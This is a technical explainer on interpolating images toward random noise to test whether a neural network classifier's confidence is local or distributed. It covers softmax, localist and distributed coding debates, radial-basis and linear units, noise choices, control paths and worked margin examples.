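# Interpolating from an image to noise to test whether a classifier's response is local or distributed

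## Classifier confidence and the meanings of local and distributed

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines the outputs of the previous layer using weights set by training. Interpolation to noise tests such a network using only its inputs and outputs. The experimenter blends a natural picture step by step with a pattern of random pixels and records how much probability the network still gives to the picture's class. Sometimes the probability drops sharply after a little noise is added, and the plot shows a narrow peak at the picture. One interpretation is that the network's response is local, meaning that it is high only near particular examples. If the probability stays high over a long stretch,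 the response can be interpreted as distributed, meaning that it is a sum of many weak contributions and can stay high far from any example.

Researchers have used "local" and "distributed" in different senses for decades. The conclusions the plot can support depend on which sense the reader has in mind.

### From pixels to confidence

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which can serve as the coordinates of a single point in a space with 784 axes, called the input space. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Two pictures are close together when their pixel values differ little, and the straight line between them contains all the blends of the two.

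Almost every point in the space of possible images looks like static. In a white noise image, each pixel value is random and independent of the others. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong class.

For any point in input space the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Suppose a network with three classes receives a picture of a cat:

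| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| truck | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The confidence is the probability of the picture's own class, here 0.844. The margin is the logit of that class minus the highest other logit, here 4 − 2 = 2. A positive margin means the network classifies the picture correctly. If the dog logit rose to 5, the margin would be −1, the confidence would drop to 0.265 and the network would classify the picture as "dog".

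Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 give exactly the probabilities in the table, so a steady confidence does not show that the cat logit is unchanged, because all three logits may have moved together. Confidence also flattens out near 1. If the cat logit's lead over both rivals falls from 20 to 10, confidence falls only from about 0.999999996 to 0.9999, which is too small a change to see on a plot.

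Confidence also depends on the number of classes, so it can vary greatly for the same margin. A margin of 2 over a single serious rival gives a confidence of 88 per cent, while the same margin over 999 rivals with equal logits gives only 0.7 per cent, although the class still ranks first.

### One unit for a class, or a pattern over many

One meaning of "local", which we can set aside, is spatial. A unit is spatially local if it responds to only one patch of the image, such as the corner containing the ear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the word in roughly this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* when they described the weights of one of their networks as "more localized". Changing the pixels outside such a unit's patch can move the image a long way through input space without changing the unit's response.

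In cognitive science, "local" and "distributed" describe how the units inside a network represent things. Later writers start from the definitions that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. For a classifier, the entities are the classes. A local code would have one hidden unit (one between the input and output layers) for "cat", while a distributed code would have a pattern over hundreds of hidden units, most of them also active for dogs or trucks.

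A code is local only relative to a chosen set of entities. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, by Plaut and McClelland, illustrates this with an early model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The word layer is local relative to words. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, because "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also used for other words. A classifier's output layer with one logit per class is local relative to the classes by construction, whatever the hidden layers do, so whether the code is local or distributed is an open question only for the hidden layers.

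Most researchers expect distributed codes there, in both brains and artificial networks. The main case for local codes came from psychology. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that the field had underrated localist models, and that a model is localist if it has local representations, even if it also has distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, restated the definition as requiring at least one unit that responds maximally to each familiar item of the relevant type. Several units may respond maximally to the same item, which protects the model against the loss of any one of them. A unit may also respond to other items, but more weakly the less they resemble its own.

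In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective neurons support theories with "grandmother cells", neurons that each stand for one familiar person or thing. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he describes such a neuron as responding most strongly to one familiar category and less to similar ones, with identification happening when its firing passes a threshold. He also concedes that hardly anyone apart from "a few oddballs" takes the hypothesis seriously.

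Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010, arguing in part that activity cannot settle whether a code is localist or distributed in the way Bowers wanted. A localist unit becomes partly active for items that resemble its own. In the reading model, for example, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". Most localist theories also assume redundant copies of each unit. Under either kind of code, then, we should expect several units to be active for one item and each unit to be at least partly active for several items. Hinton and colleagues had said much the same in 1986 about local units that pass activation to their neighbours.

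A very selective neuron doesn't prove the localist case either. Plaut and McClelland cite a recording in which one of 850 neurons responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Nobody knows how that neuron would have responded to other faces. An experimenter would have to test a unit on every possible thing to show that it responds to only one.

Page used the same ambiguity in his 2017 paper to defend localism. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They concluded that the code was truly distributed. Page objected that graded local units would produce the same growth. For example, a unit that stands for his great-aunt would respond more to his grandmother, who looked like her, than to a wrestler, so it would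 help distinguish the grandmother from the wrestler even though it stands for neither. He simulated a localist network on 110 face patterns, each a list of 50 numbers, and reproduced the trend in the monkey data.

The two camps disagree about the brain, but both argue, for opposite purposes, that activity spread over several units fits either view. This also applies to artificial networks. On Plaut and McClelland's account, the views differ in where the connections store knowledge. Deleting the unit for "time" from the reading model leaves it unable to recognize "time" as a word, but if the connections of many units held that knowledge, there would be no single unit to delete.

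Plaut and McClelland's other objection is that it is unclear what counts as one thing. A person can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so no unit can already have been dedicated to that slice. A single unit for toast in general would not distinguish between kinds of toast whose differences matter in some contexts. If every slice the person has eaten has its own unit, recognising a new slice uses all of those units together, so the knowledge is no longer local. Bowers answered that the theory requires units only for things a person can identify, so a particular tulip needs its own unit only if the person can tell it from other tulips. The problem is milder for a classifier, because its designers have fixed the list of classes, but it remains when we try to decide whether a hidden unit stands for "cat" or for "tabby, seen from the left".

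Researchers still use the terms "local" and "distributed." *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) applies them to language models, and *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reports interpretable local codes inside a distributed network.

### Near one point, or across the space

Engineers who fit functions to data use "local" differently, to refer to the part of input space in which a unit is active. Collins and Jin use separate terms for the two meanings in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*. They reserve "grandmother cell" for the higher levels of processing and use "local coding" for any set of cells that each respond to a patch of stimulus space, with a response that falls off towards the edges of the patch.

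The standard example is the radial-basis unit. It stores a point in input space, its centre, and responds according to the distance between the input and that centre. Platt (1991), in *A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation*, used the Gaussian form

response = exp(−d² / s²),

where d is the distance from the input to the centre and s is the unit's width. At the centre the response is 1. One width away it is 0.37, two widths away 0.018, and three widths away about 0.0001. To save computing time Platt replaced the Gaussian with a polynomial that is exactly zero beyond about 1.6 widths. His network adds a unit when an input lies far from every stored centre and the output is badly wrong, and it puts the new centre on that input. Because the new unit is silent elsewhere, it hardly disturbs what the network has already learned. Wettschereck and Dietterich note that one can interpret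 the centres as prototypes.

A weighted-sum unit has no centre. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products:

response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. In most networks a simple nonlinear function follows. The sum rises steadily as the input moves in the direction of the weights, and it does not change at all when the input moves at right angles to them. Each pixel may contribute very little. With 784 pixels, weights that average 0.05 in size and a change of 0.1 to every pixel in the favourable direction, the sum still moves by 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial perturbations to this addition of small effects. A score of this kind is the "distributed response" of the interpolation test: many weak contributions from across the input, and no stored example near which the score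 has to peak.

The two kinds of unit are closely related. The squared distance between an input and a centre equals the squared length of the input plus the squared length of the centre, minus twice the weighted sum that uses the centre's values as weights. A radial-basis unit and a weighted-sum unit with matching weights therefore rank inputs of equal length in the same order. Their rankings can differ when the length varies. For example, if an input matches the centre, doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum but moves the input away from the centre.

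Goodfellow and colleagues compared networks of both kinds on handwritten digits, using adversarial perturbations that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. A softmax classifier built directly on weighted sums got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A network of radial-basis units got 55.4 per cent wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that radial-basis units tolerate no significant transformation of the input and so generalise poorly, and their own attempts to train deep networks of such units largely failed. Collins and Jin describe another limitation of stored centres. Even 100 on-or-off inputs allow about 10³⁰ different stimuli, and patches around stored points can cover only a minute fraction of them.

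This use of "local" is easy to confuse with the one about hidden units, partly because of the wording in the literature. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, used "local representations" to mean that only a few units respond to any given input. This describes regions of input space and does not imply that any class has its own unit. *Instance-based manifesto?* (2000), a reply to Page, objected to a related confusion, pointing out that a model can work from stored instances without having local representations.

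Two small networks show that a classifier's response can be local when its code for a class is not, and vice versa. In the first, 200 radial-basis units each store a different cat photograph, and the cat logit is the sum of their responses. The logit is high only near those photographs, so the response is local in input space. But no hidden unit stands for "cat", and the knowledge of the class is spread across the connections of all 200 units. Plaut and McClelland refused to call this arrangement localist when they discussed toast. In the second network, a single weighted-sum unit feeds only the cat logit. The code for the class is completely local, but the unit's response extends without limit in the direction of its weights.

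Spratling and Johnson (2004) made a general version of this point in neuroscience, in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*. Weighted-sum units produce a local code if each one responds best to a whole input pattern, and a distributed code if each one responds best to a feature that several patterns share. Both codes use the same formula for a unit, so the type of code cannot be determined from how a single unit responds.

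The interpolation test records a logit, a margin or a confidence at a series of points along a line in input space from an image to noise. It can show how far from the image the score stays high along that line. The test doesn't record the activity of hidden units, so concluding that one hidden unit represents the class, or that many share it, requires a further argument.

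## How to draw the line and record the response

To blend a picture with noise, the experimenter takes a weighted average of the two at every pixel. If x is the picture and n is the noise pattern, the blend is

x(α) = (1 − α)x + αn,

where the mixing fraction α runs from 0 at the picture to 1 at the noise. On a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel with value 0.9 in the picture and 0.2 in the noise has value 0.725 at α = 0.25. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the same formula with the weights swapped. Their variable is the picture's share of the blend, so their curves rise where the ones described here fall.

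The test has five steps:

1. Choose pictures that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Draw a noise pattern of the same size as the picture.
3. Compute x(α) at evenly spaced values of α. A spacing of 0.01 gives 101 blends.
4. Run the classifier on each blend and store all the logits. Confidence and margin follow from them, but nobody can recover the logits from a confidence that has rounded to 1.
5. Repeat with many noise patterns for each picture, and with many pictures.

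The computation takes little time. With 200 pictures, 20 noise patterns for each picture and 101 blends per line, the classifier has to label 404,000 images. Borji and Lin ran a million small colour images through standard networks in about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

### What to read off a curve

The simplest measurement is the value of α at which the class changes, where the margin first falls to zero. Experimenters often look for this point by repeated halving. They test the middle of the line, keep the half whose ends have different classes, and repeat. Ten rounds locate a class change to within 0.001. *DeepVisualInsight* (2022), which presents a tool for visualising how a classifier develops during training, also mixes pairs of inputs from different classes to find points on the boundary between them. It uses mixing because a search guided by the network's gradients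 takes much more computation.

Halving can miss the first change. Suppose a classifier stops predicting the picture's class at α = 0.2, predicts it again from 0.4 and stops for good at 0.7. At the midpoint, 0.5, it predicts that class, so the search moves to the upper half and reports 0.7. It is safer to scan the whole line first and then use halving to locate each change the scan finds more precisely. The scan also gives the number of changes and the class that replaces the original one.

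The second reading is the width of the fall, which is the distance in α between the points where confidence first drops below 90 per cent and first drops below 10 per cent. If those points are 0.30 and 0.34, the width is 0.04. With only two classes, the margin falls from about 2.2 to −2.2 over this distance.

Some curves never fall below 10 per cent, because a classifier has to give some answer to pure noise and may still give the picture's class a substantial score. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, is an extreme case. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), natural images typically score about 0.3 against vague prompts such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. A CLIP curve therefore has very little room to fall, so the experimenter should report the score at the noise end along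 with the width. If a confidence curve hasn't reached 10 per cent by α = 1, the experimenter should record it as "not reached". Leaving out these curves, which are the flattest, would make the typical fall look narrower than it is.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured width in a similar way. They take a line between two inputs that the network puts in different classes and measure the length of the part where the difference between the two classes' probabilities is within a chosen range, usually 0 to 0.75. They call the average of this length over many lines the boundary thickness. In their main experiments, each line ran from a training picture to an adversarial example made from it. They evaluated the network at 128 points on each line and averaged over 320 lines.

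This width can mislead when the response swings back and forth between two classes. The total length between the levels can be the same for two swings as for twenty, although the network with twenty is much easier to fool. Counting the class changes as well distinguishes the two cases.

The other problem is that a line may cross the boundary at a slant. If it meets a flat boundary at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, the fall takes twice the distance it would head-on. Yang and colleagues saw this effect when they drew lines between random pairs of training pictures instead of towards adversarial examples. Every network's thickness was much larger, though the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. Noise patterns aren't chosen to make the line meet the boundary head-on, so a wide fall on the way to noise may come from a gradual response or a slanted crossing, and the experimenter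 can't tell which from the width alone.

The third reading is the position of the peak. The score peaks at the picture only if it is lower on both sides. A line that starts at α = 0 covers only one side, so the experimenter can extend it to negative values. At α = −0.2, for example, the formula gives 1.2x − 0.2n, a slightly exaggerated picture with some of the noise subtracted. If the margin keeps rising in that direction, the picture is not at the peak. Margin or logit works better than confidence here because confidence flattens out near 1.

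A flat confidence curve gives a lower bound on how far the response extends in that direction, because confidence may drop just beyond the end of the line. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports lines on which confidence in the picture's class stays close to 1.0 up to the endpoint but collapses even slightly past it. An algorithm found those endpoints by moving the picture towards another one while holding confidence high, so they aren't lines to noise.

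Finally, the experimenter records how much the readings vary across noise patterns for one picture, which shows whether the result depends on the particular pattern. The experimenter records the variation across pictures separately, because some pictures start much closer to a boundary than others. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles are a reasonable summary of each, and they still work if a few curves are marked "not reached".

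### Which noise, and on what scale

The definition of white noise doesn't specify how bright each pixel can be. In uniform noise, every brightness between black and white is equally likely, as in the noise images of *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020). Black-and-white noise uses only the two extremes. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, usually centred on mid-grey.

To make phase-scrambled noise, a program splits a picture into waves of different widths and directions, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds the waves back together. The result is a blotchy texture with the original's contrast and balance of coarse and fine detail, but without its outlines. White noise, by contrast, has far more fine grain than a natural picture. If confidence drops early on the way to white noise but late on the way to phase-scrambled noise, the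 fine grain probably caused the early drop.

The type of noise also determines the line's length. The table gives the straight-line distance in input space from a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture to each type of noise, assuming that the picture's 3,072 values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Yang and colleagues used a similar standard deviation, about 0.20, for each colour channel of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

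| Noise | Standard deviation of pixel values | Distance from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, matched to the picture's contrast | 0.20 | 15.7 |
| Phase-scrambled copy of the picture | 0.20 | 15.7 |
| Uniform | 0.29 | 19.5 |
| Black-and-white | 0.50 | 29.8 |

A class change six units from the picture would appear at α = 0.31 on the line to uniform noise and at α = 0.20 on the line to black-and-white noise. Reporting the distance as well as α makes it clear that both changes occur equally far from the picture.

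Distances depend on input normalisation. For most networks, a preprocessing step subtracts a fixed average from the pixel values and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Dividing by about 0.2 multiplies every distance by about five, and Yang and colleagues warn that their thickness values include this factor. The mixing fraction is unaffected, because normalising a blend gives the same result as blending the normalised images. Preprocessing that rescales each image separately to a standard contrast does change the curve. It undoes any fading of the picture, so only the ratio of picture to noise matters.

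Some experimenters keep the picture at full strength and add noise to it, instead of fading the picture as the noise increases. The line then has no natural end, because the noise has no natural maximum. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes this method in studies of human vision. The experimenter adds Gaussian white noise to a picture from one of two classes, asks an observer to name the class, and uses the mistakes to estimate the template the observer has in mind.

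Added noise also pushes pixels out of the valid range. Programs usually clip these pixels, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This changes the average brightness as well as the noise. On a black background, clipping removes the negative half of the noise, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 raises the average pixel value from 0 to 0.10. A mixture of two valid images never needs clipping, since a weighted average lies between the values it averages.

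The experimenter should also find out whether the network's training included noise. Yang and colleagues trained networks with a method they call noisy mixup, which blends training pictures with pure noise and blends the labels in the same proportion. Pure noise has its own label, "NONE". A network that learned this task perfectly would give a picture's class a confidence of exactly 1 − α along the line, falling in a straight line from 1 to 0. This slope would reflect the training labels, so it should not be taken as evidence of a distributed response.

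### Fading and noise on the same line

Mixing does two things to the picture at once. This is easier to see after rewriting the formula around a plain grey image g, whose every pixel equals the average brightness of the noise:

x(α) = g + (1 − α)(x − g) + α(n − g).

The middle term is the picture's difference from grey, which shrinks as α grows. The last term is the noise's difference from grey, which grows with α. Confidence may fall because of the fading, the noise or their combination.

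The two changes also don't cancel in overall contrast, which here means the standard deviation of the pixel values. Suppose that picture and noise both average mid-grey, have the same variance σ² and are independent. Variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. The blend therefore has variance

(1 − α)²σ² + α²σ².

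At the midpoint the variance is 0.25σ² + 0.25σ², half the original, so the contrast is √0.5, or about 0.71, of the original. At α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 the contrast is 0.79 of the original. A straight line between two images of equal contrast thus passes through images with lower contrast, and a classifier that is sensitive to contrast may respond to the drop. The point of lowest contrast depends on the noise. For the photograph in the table above and uniform noise, it is at α = 0.32, where the contrast is 0.82 of the photograph's.

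A path that keeps the variance constant removes the dip. The experimenter first scales the noise to the picture's contrast, and then divides both departures from grey by the factor by which contrast would have fallen:

v(α) = g + [(1 − α)(x − g) + α(n − g)] / √((1 − α)² + α²).

At the midpoint, the picture and the noise each have weight 0.71 instead of 0.5. Their ratio at every α is the same as on the straight line, so the two curves can be compared point by point. If the class changes at α = 0.3 on the straight line and at 0.45 on the constant-variance path, the loss of contrast on the straight line contributed to the earlier change. Because the constant-variance path is an arc, some pixels need clipping. For example, where the picture and the noise are both white, the formula gives 1.21 at the midpoint.

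Even at constant contrast, the picture fades as the noise grows. To separate these two effects, the experimenter needs a control line to plain grey, (1 − α)x + αg, on which the picture fades exactly as before but no noise appears. The opposite control adds noise to the unfaded picture.

| Path | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing with noise | 1 − α | α |
| Fading to grey | 1 − α | 0 |
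| Adding noise | 1 | α |
| Constant variance | (1 − α) / √((1 − α)² + α²) | α / √((1 − α)² + α²) |

Suppose a classifier stops predicting the class at α = 0.3 on the mixing line. If it also stops at 0.3 on the line to grey, fading is enough to explain the result, and the curve gives little evidence about the effect of noise. If it predicts the class until 0.9 on the grey line but stops when the experimenter adds noise alone at weight 0.3, the noise is responsible. If it still predicts the class at 0.3 in both controls, only fading and noise together change the prediction.

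The control grey has to match the average of the noise, and this matters most for handwritten digits. They are mostly black, so mixing a digit with noise that averages mid-grey brightens the background, to an average of 0.15 at α = 0.3. A control line to mid-grey includes the same brightening. If the control line went to black instead, the effect of the brightening would be wrongly attributed to the noise. The contrast calculation above also needs to be changed for digits, because it assumed that both images average mid-grey.

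### Averaging many curves

Averaging the curves for all noise patterns can produce a shape that none of the individual curves has. Suppose that on every line confidence falls from 1 to 0 almost vertically, and that the position of the drop is evenly spread between α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. The average confidence is then 90 per cent at α = 0.26 and 10 per cent at α = 0.74, so the averaged fall has a width of 0.48, even if each separate fall has a width of 0.01. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the classifier loses confidence gradually.

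Averaging also produces the smooth curve in Borji and Lin's results. They mixed handwritten digits with white noise and plotted a network's accuracy, which rose in an S shape as the digit's share of the blend grew. The network is either right or wrong on any one blend, so accuracy along a single line changes only in abrupt steps. The slope of the averaged curve reflects how much the crossing points differ between lines, not how steeply confidence falls on any of them.

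The remedy is to measure the width on each curve and report the distribution of widths. For a plot, the experimenter can preserve the typical steepness by shifting every curve so that its class change falls at zero before averaging. A separate histogram can show where the class changes occur. Drawing a few dozen individual curves faintly on one chart also shows whether the average is representative.

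### The experiment by Blazek and Lin

No published work appears to have proposed using such a curve to test whether a response is local or distributed. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), for example, uses those terms for how neurons encode concepts. The closest published procedure is in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, by Blazek and Lin (2020), who wanted to compare an ordinary network with their own "essence neural network". The ordinary network was trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together, step by step, to reduce errors. They built the essence neural network mostly without gradient descent. Its training method sorts the examples of each class into subgroups, then trains each unit to separate some groups from others with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on both sides.

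They used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and simple images of rectangles. For every test image that both networks classified correctly (about 96 per cent of the digits and 99 per cent of the rectangles), they chose 20 targets. A target was either a test image from a different class or white noise made of random black and white pixels. They moved from the image towards each target, found the point at which the network changed its predicted class, and recorded the average difference per pixel between that point and the starting image.

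The class changed at about the same distance in both types of network when the line ran towards another image. When the line ran towards white noise, the class changed farther from the starting image in the essence network than in the ordinary one. Blazek and Lin plot the distributions of these distances and compare them in words, without giving an average for either type.

Their distances to the noise targets are easy to convert into mixing fractions. If black and white are equally likely, the expected difference between a noise pixel and any picture pixel is half the brightness range. An average pixel difference of 0.15 would therefore mean a class change at about α = 0.3. The conversion is different for image targets because two digits share most of their black background, which makes the line between them much shorter. Distances towards images and towards noise should therefore not be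 compared as if they were fractions of the same line.

Blazek and Lin used only noise patterns that the networks placed in a different class from the starting image, which limits what the design can show about local and distributed responses. Every line had to include a class change, so a response that stayed high all the way to the noise could not appear in the results. The restriction could also affect some classes more than others. Borji and Lin found that their digit network labelled most white noise as "8", so few noise patterns would qualify as targets for a picture of an 8 in a network like that.

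They also recorded only the class change, not the confidence along the way. A score that declines steadily from the image can cross the boundary at the same point as one that stays flat and then collapses, so the distance does not distinguish a narrow peak from a plateau. Without a control line from the image to grey, it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two networks came from the noise and how much from fainter digits on a brighter background.

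Blazek and Lin used the experiment to measure robustness, so these are not faults in their use of it. They took the essence network's greater distance towards noise as a sign that it places its boundaries more safely. They supported this with separate tests in which the network tolerated more added Gaussian noise and was several times harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. Their paper also discusses distributed and localized representations, but it bases that discussion on the activity of hidden units in response to 350 test digits, not on the interpolation distances.

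## The curve each kind of response predicts

The shape of the response curve depends on the formula for the classifier's units. A classifier that sums weighted pixels gives a straight line, and one that stores the picture itself gives a bell curve. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output zero for negative input, gives a series of connected straight segments.

### Deriving the three shapes

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Every pixel of the blend is a weighted average of its value in the picture and its value in the noise, so the logit is the same weighted average of its values at the two ends:

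z(α) = (1 − α)z(0) + αz(1).

This is a straight line in α, and so is the difference between two logits, which makes the margin straight when there are only two classes. With more classes, the margin is the smallest of the differences between the class's logit and each of the others. It can bend where a different class's logit becomes the largest of the others, but only downwards, because it is the minimum of several straight lines.

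Suppose a radial-basis unit of width s has its centre at the picture itself and the line has length D. The blend at α is then αD away from the centre, and the Gaussian formula gives a response of

exp(−α²D²/s²).

This is half of a bell curve, with its peak at the picture. Its width in units of α is s/D. For example, a unit with s = 5.5 has a width of 0.28 on the line to uniform noise, where D = 19.5.

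A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along the mixing line, a first-layer unit's sum changes linearly, so its output is a straight line except for a bend where the sum crosses zero. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs and applies the same rule, which creates more bends. The logits are therefore continuous curves made of straight pieces.

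With enough pieces, such a curve can have almost any shape. Three ReLUs can make a narrow tent that peaks at the picture. If r is the ReLU function, r(α + w) − 2r(α) + r(α − w) rises from zero at α = −w to w at α = 0 and returns to zero at α = w. So the formula for the units doesn't determine whether a ReLU network gives a line, a plateau or a peak. That depends on the weights it learns in training.

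In theory, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that in a network with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the exact number of pieces on lines through a training digit and the all-zero input. The count began close to one piece per unit, dipped early in training and then recovered. At that rate, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units would have about 190 pieces on the whole line, and fewer on the segment between a picture and a noise pattern.

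### A worked example

Take two classifiers with two classes each. Both have a margin of 10 at the picture and about −2 at the noise. The first is linear and the second has one radial-basis unit centred on the picture:

linear margin = 10 − 12α

radial margin = −2 + 12·exp(−α²/0.08)

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−margin)).

| α | Linear margin | Linear confidence | Radial margin | Radial confidence |
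|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.99995 | 10.0 | 0.99995 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9995 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.995 | −0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.94 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The linear classifier's confidence stays above 90 per cent until α = 0.65, and its predicted class changes at 0.83. The radial classifier's confidence drops below 90 per cent at 0.29, and its predicted class changes at 0.38. The usual reading is correct in this case, because the distributed response produces the long plateau and the local response produces the narrow peak.

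Both curves end at 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent needed to measure the width of the fall, so the experimenter would have to record the width as "not reached" for both. The linear classifier would reach 10 per cent just past the noise, at α = 1.02, but the radial one never would, because its margin levels off at −2.

### Why confidence can stay flat

The linear classifier's plateau appears only in its confidence. The margin falls steadily, by 1.2 for every tenth of the way from the image to the noise. By the halfway point, the margin has dropped from 10 to 4, but the confidence has fallen by less than two percentage points.

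The reason is the slope of the softmax function. If p is the confidence in a two-class problem, then

slope of confidence = p(1 − p) × slope of margin.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the class boundary but only 0.000045 at the picture. The linear classifier's confidence therefore falls about 5,500 times faster at the boundary, although its margin falls at the same rate in both places.

The length of the plateau also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every weight and constant in the linear classifier gives a margin of 20 − 24α, and confidence then stays above 90 per cent until α = 0.74 instead of 0.65. Dividing the original values by five gives 2 − 2.4α. Confidence then starts at 0.88 and drops to 0.69 by the midpoint, so there is no plateau. The three versions agree on the class of every image and weight the pixels in the same proportions.

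A local response can produce a plateau as well, if the unit is wide. Suppose the radial unit's width equals the length of the line, and we choose the constants so that the margin is again 10 at the picture and −2 at the noise:

wide radial margin = −8.98 + 18.98·exp(−α²)

At the midpoint this margin is 5.8 and the confidence is 0.997, compared with 0.98 for the linear classifier. Confidence stays above 0.9 until α = 0.73. This classifier stores a single example, but an experimenter who took a long plateau as the sign of a distributed response would rank it as more distributed than the linear one.

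In trained networks the logits can flatten too. Evidence comes from research on integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a score by adding up the score's sensitivity to that pixel along a straight line from a blank image to the picture. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) brightened 30 pictures from black and tracked the response of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. For most pictures, confidence had levelled off by 20 per cent of the original brightness, so the curve was flat for mixing fractions from 0 to about 0.8. The logits and the activity of intermediate layers also levelled off.

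Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the length of this plateau on 2,500 photographs. Starting from a blank image, they found the point where the logit of the photograph's class first reached 90 per cent of its total rise. As a mixing fraction, this point averaged 0.72 for the network Inception-v3, 0.62 for ResNet-50 and 0.51 for VGG-19. A linear logit would reach that level at 0.10, and the wide radial unit above at 0.26. The networks' logits are therefore much flatter near the photograph than in either simple model. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) calls the flat part of such a curve the saturation region and the steep part the decision region.

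These lines contain no noise, so they show only the effect of fading the picture. Adding noise could end the plateau much sooner. The lines still rule out softmax as the sole cause of flat curves. Using logits instead of confidence removes the flattening that softmax adds, but any remaining plateau has several possible explanations.

### Extending the line past the picture

Extending the line to negative α separates the simple models better than the plateau does.

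| Classifier | Margin at α = −0.2 | Margin at α = 0 | Margin at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.4 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Narrow radial | 5.3 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Wide radial | 9.3 | 10 | 9.3 |

A linear margin that falls towards the noise must rise in the opposite direction, whereas a radial margin centred on the picture falls in both directions. Even the wide unit's margin falls both ways, although its confidence curve looked more distributed than the linear one. All three confidences are above 0.99 at α = −0.2, so the difference is visible only in the margin.

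A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the image usually lies inside one of the linear pieces, so the logits keep the same slope for at least a short distance on both sides of it. A margin that falls in both directions therefore needs a bend at or near the image. The experimenter can look for this bend by sampling closely around α = 0.

With more than two classes, even a linear classifier can produce such a bend, because the nearest rival class can change along the line. Suppose the cat logit leads the dog logit by 10 − 12α and the truck logit by 11 + 20α. At the picture (α = 0), the dog is the nearest rival and the margin is 10. At α = −0.2, the lead over the dog has grown to 12.4, but the lead over the truck has shrunk to 7, so the margin is 7. The margin therefore falls on both sides of the picture, although every logit is a straight line. Plotting the lead over each rival separately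 avoids this false peak.

Clipping is a more serious limitation, especially for handwritten digits. Suppose a digit contains only black pixels (0) and white pixels (1), and each noise value n lies between 0 and 1. At α = −0.2, a black pixel becomes −0.2n, which clipping sets back to 0. A white pixel becomes 1.2 − 0.2n, which is at least 1, so clipping sets it back to 1. The clipped blend is exactly the original digit, and the same happens at every negative α, so the curve there is flat whatever the classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST digits as essentially binary, so extending the blend to negative α would change them very little.

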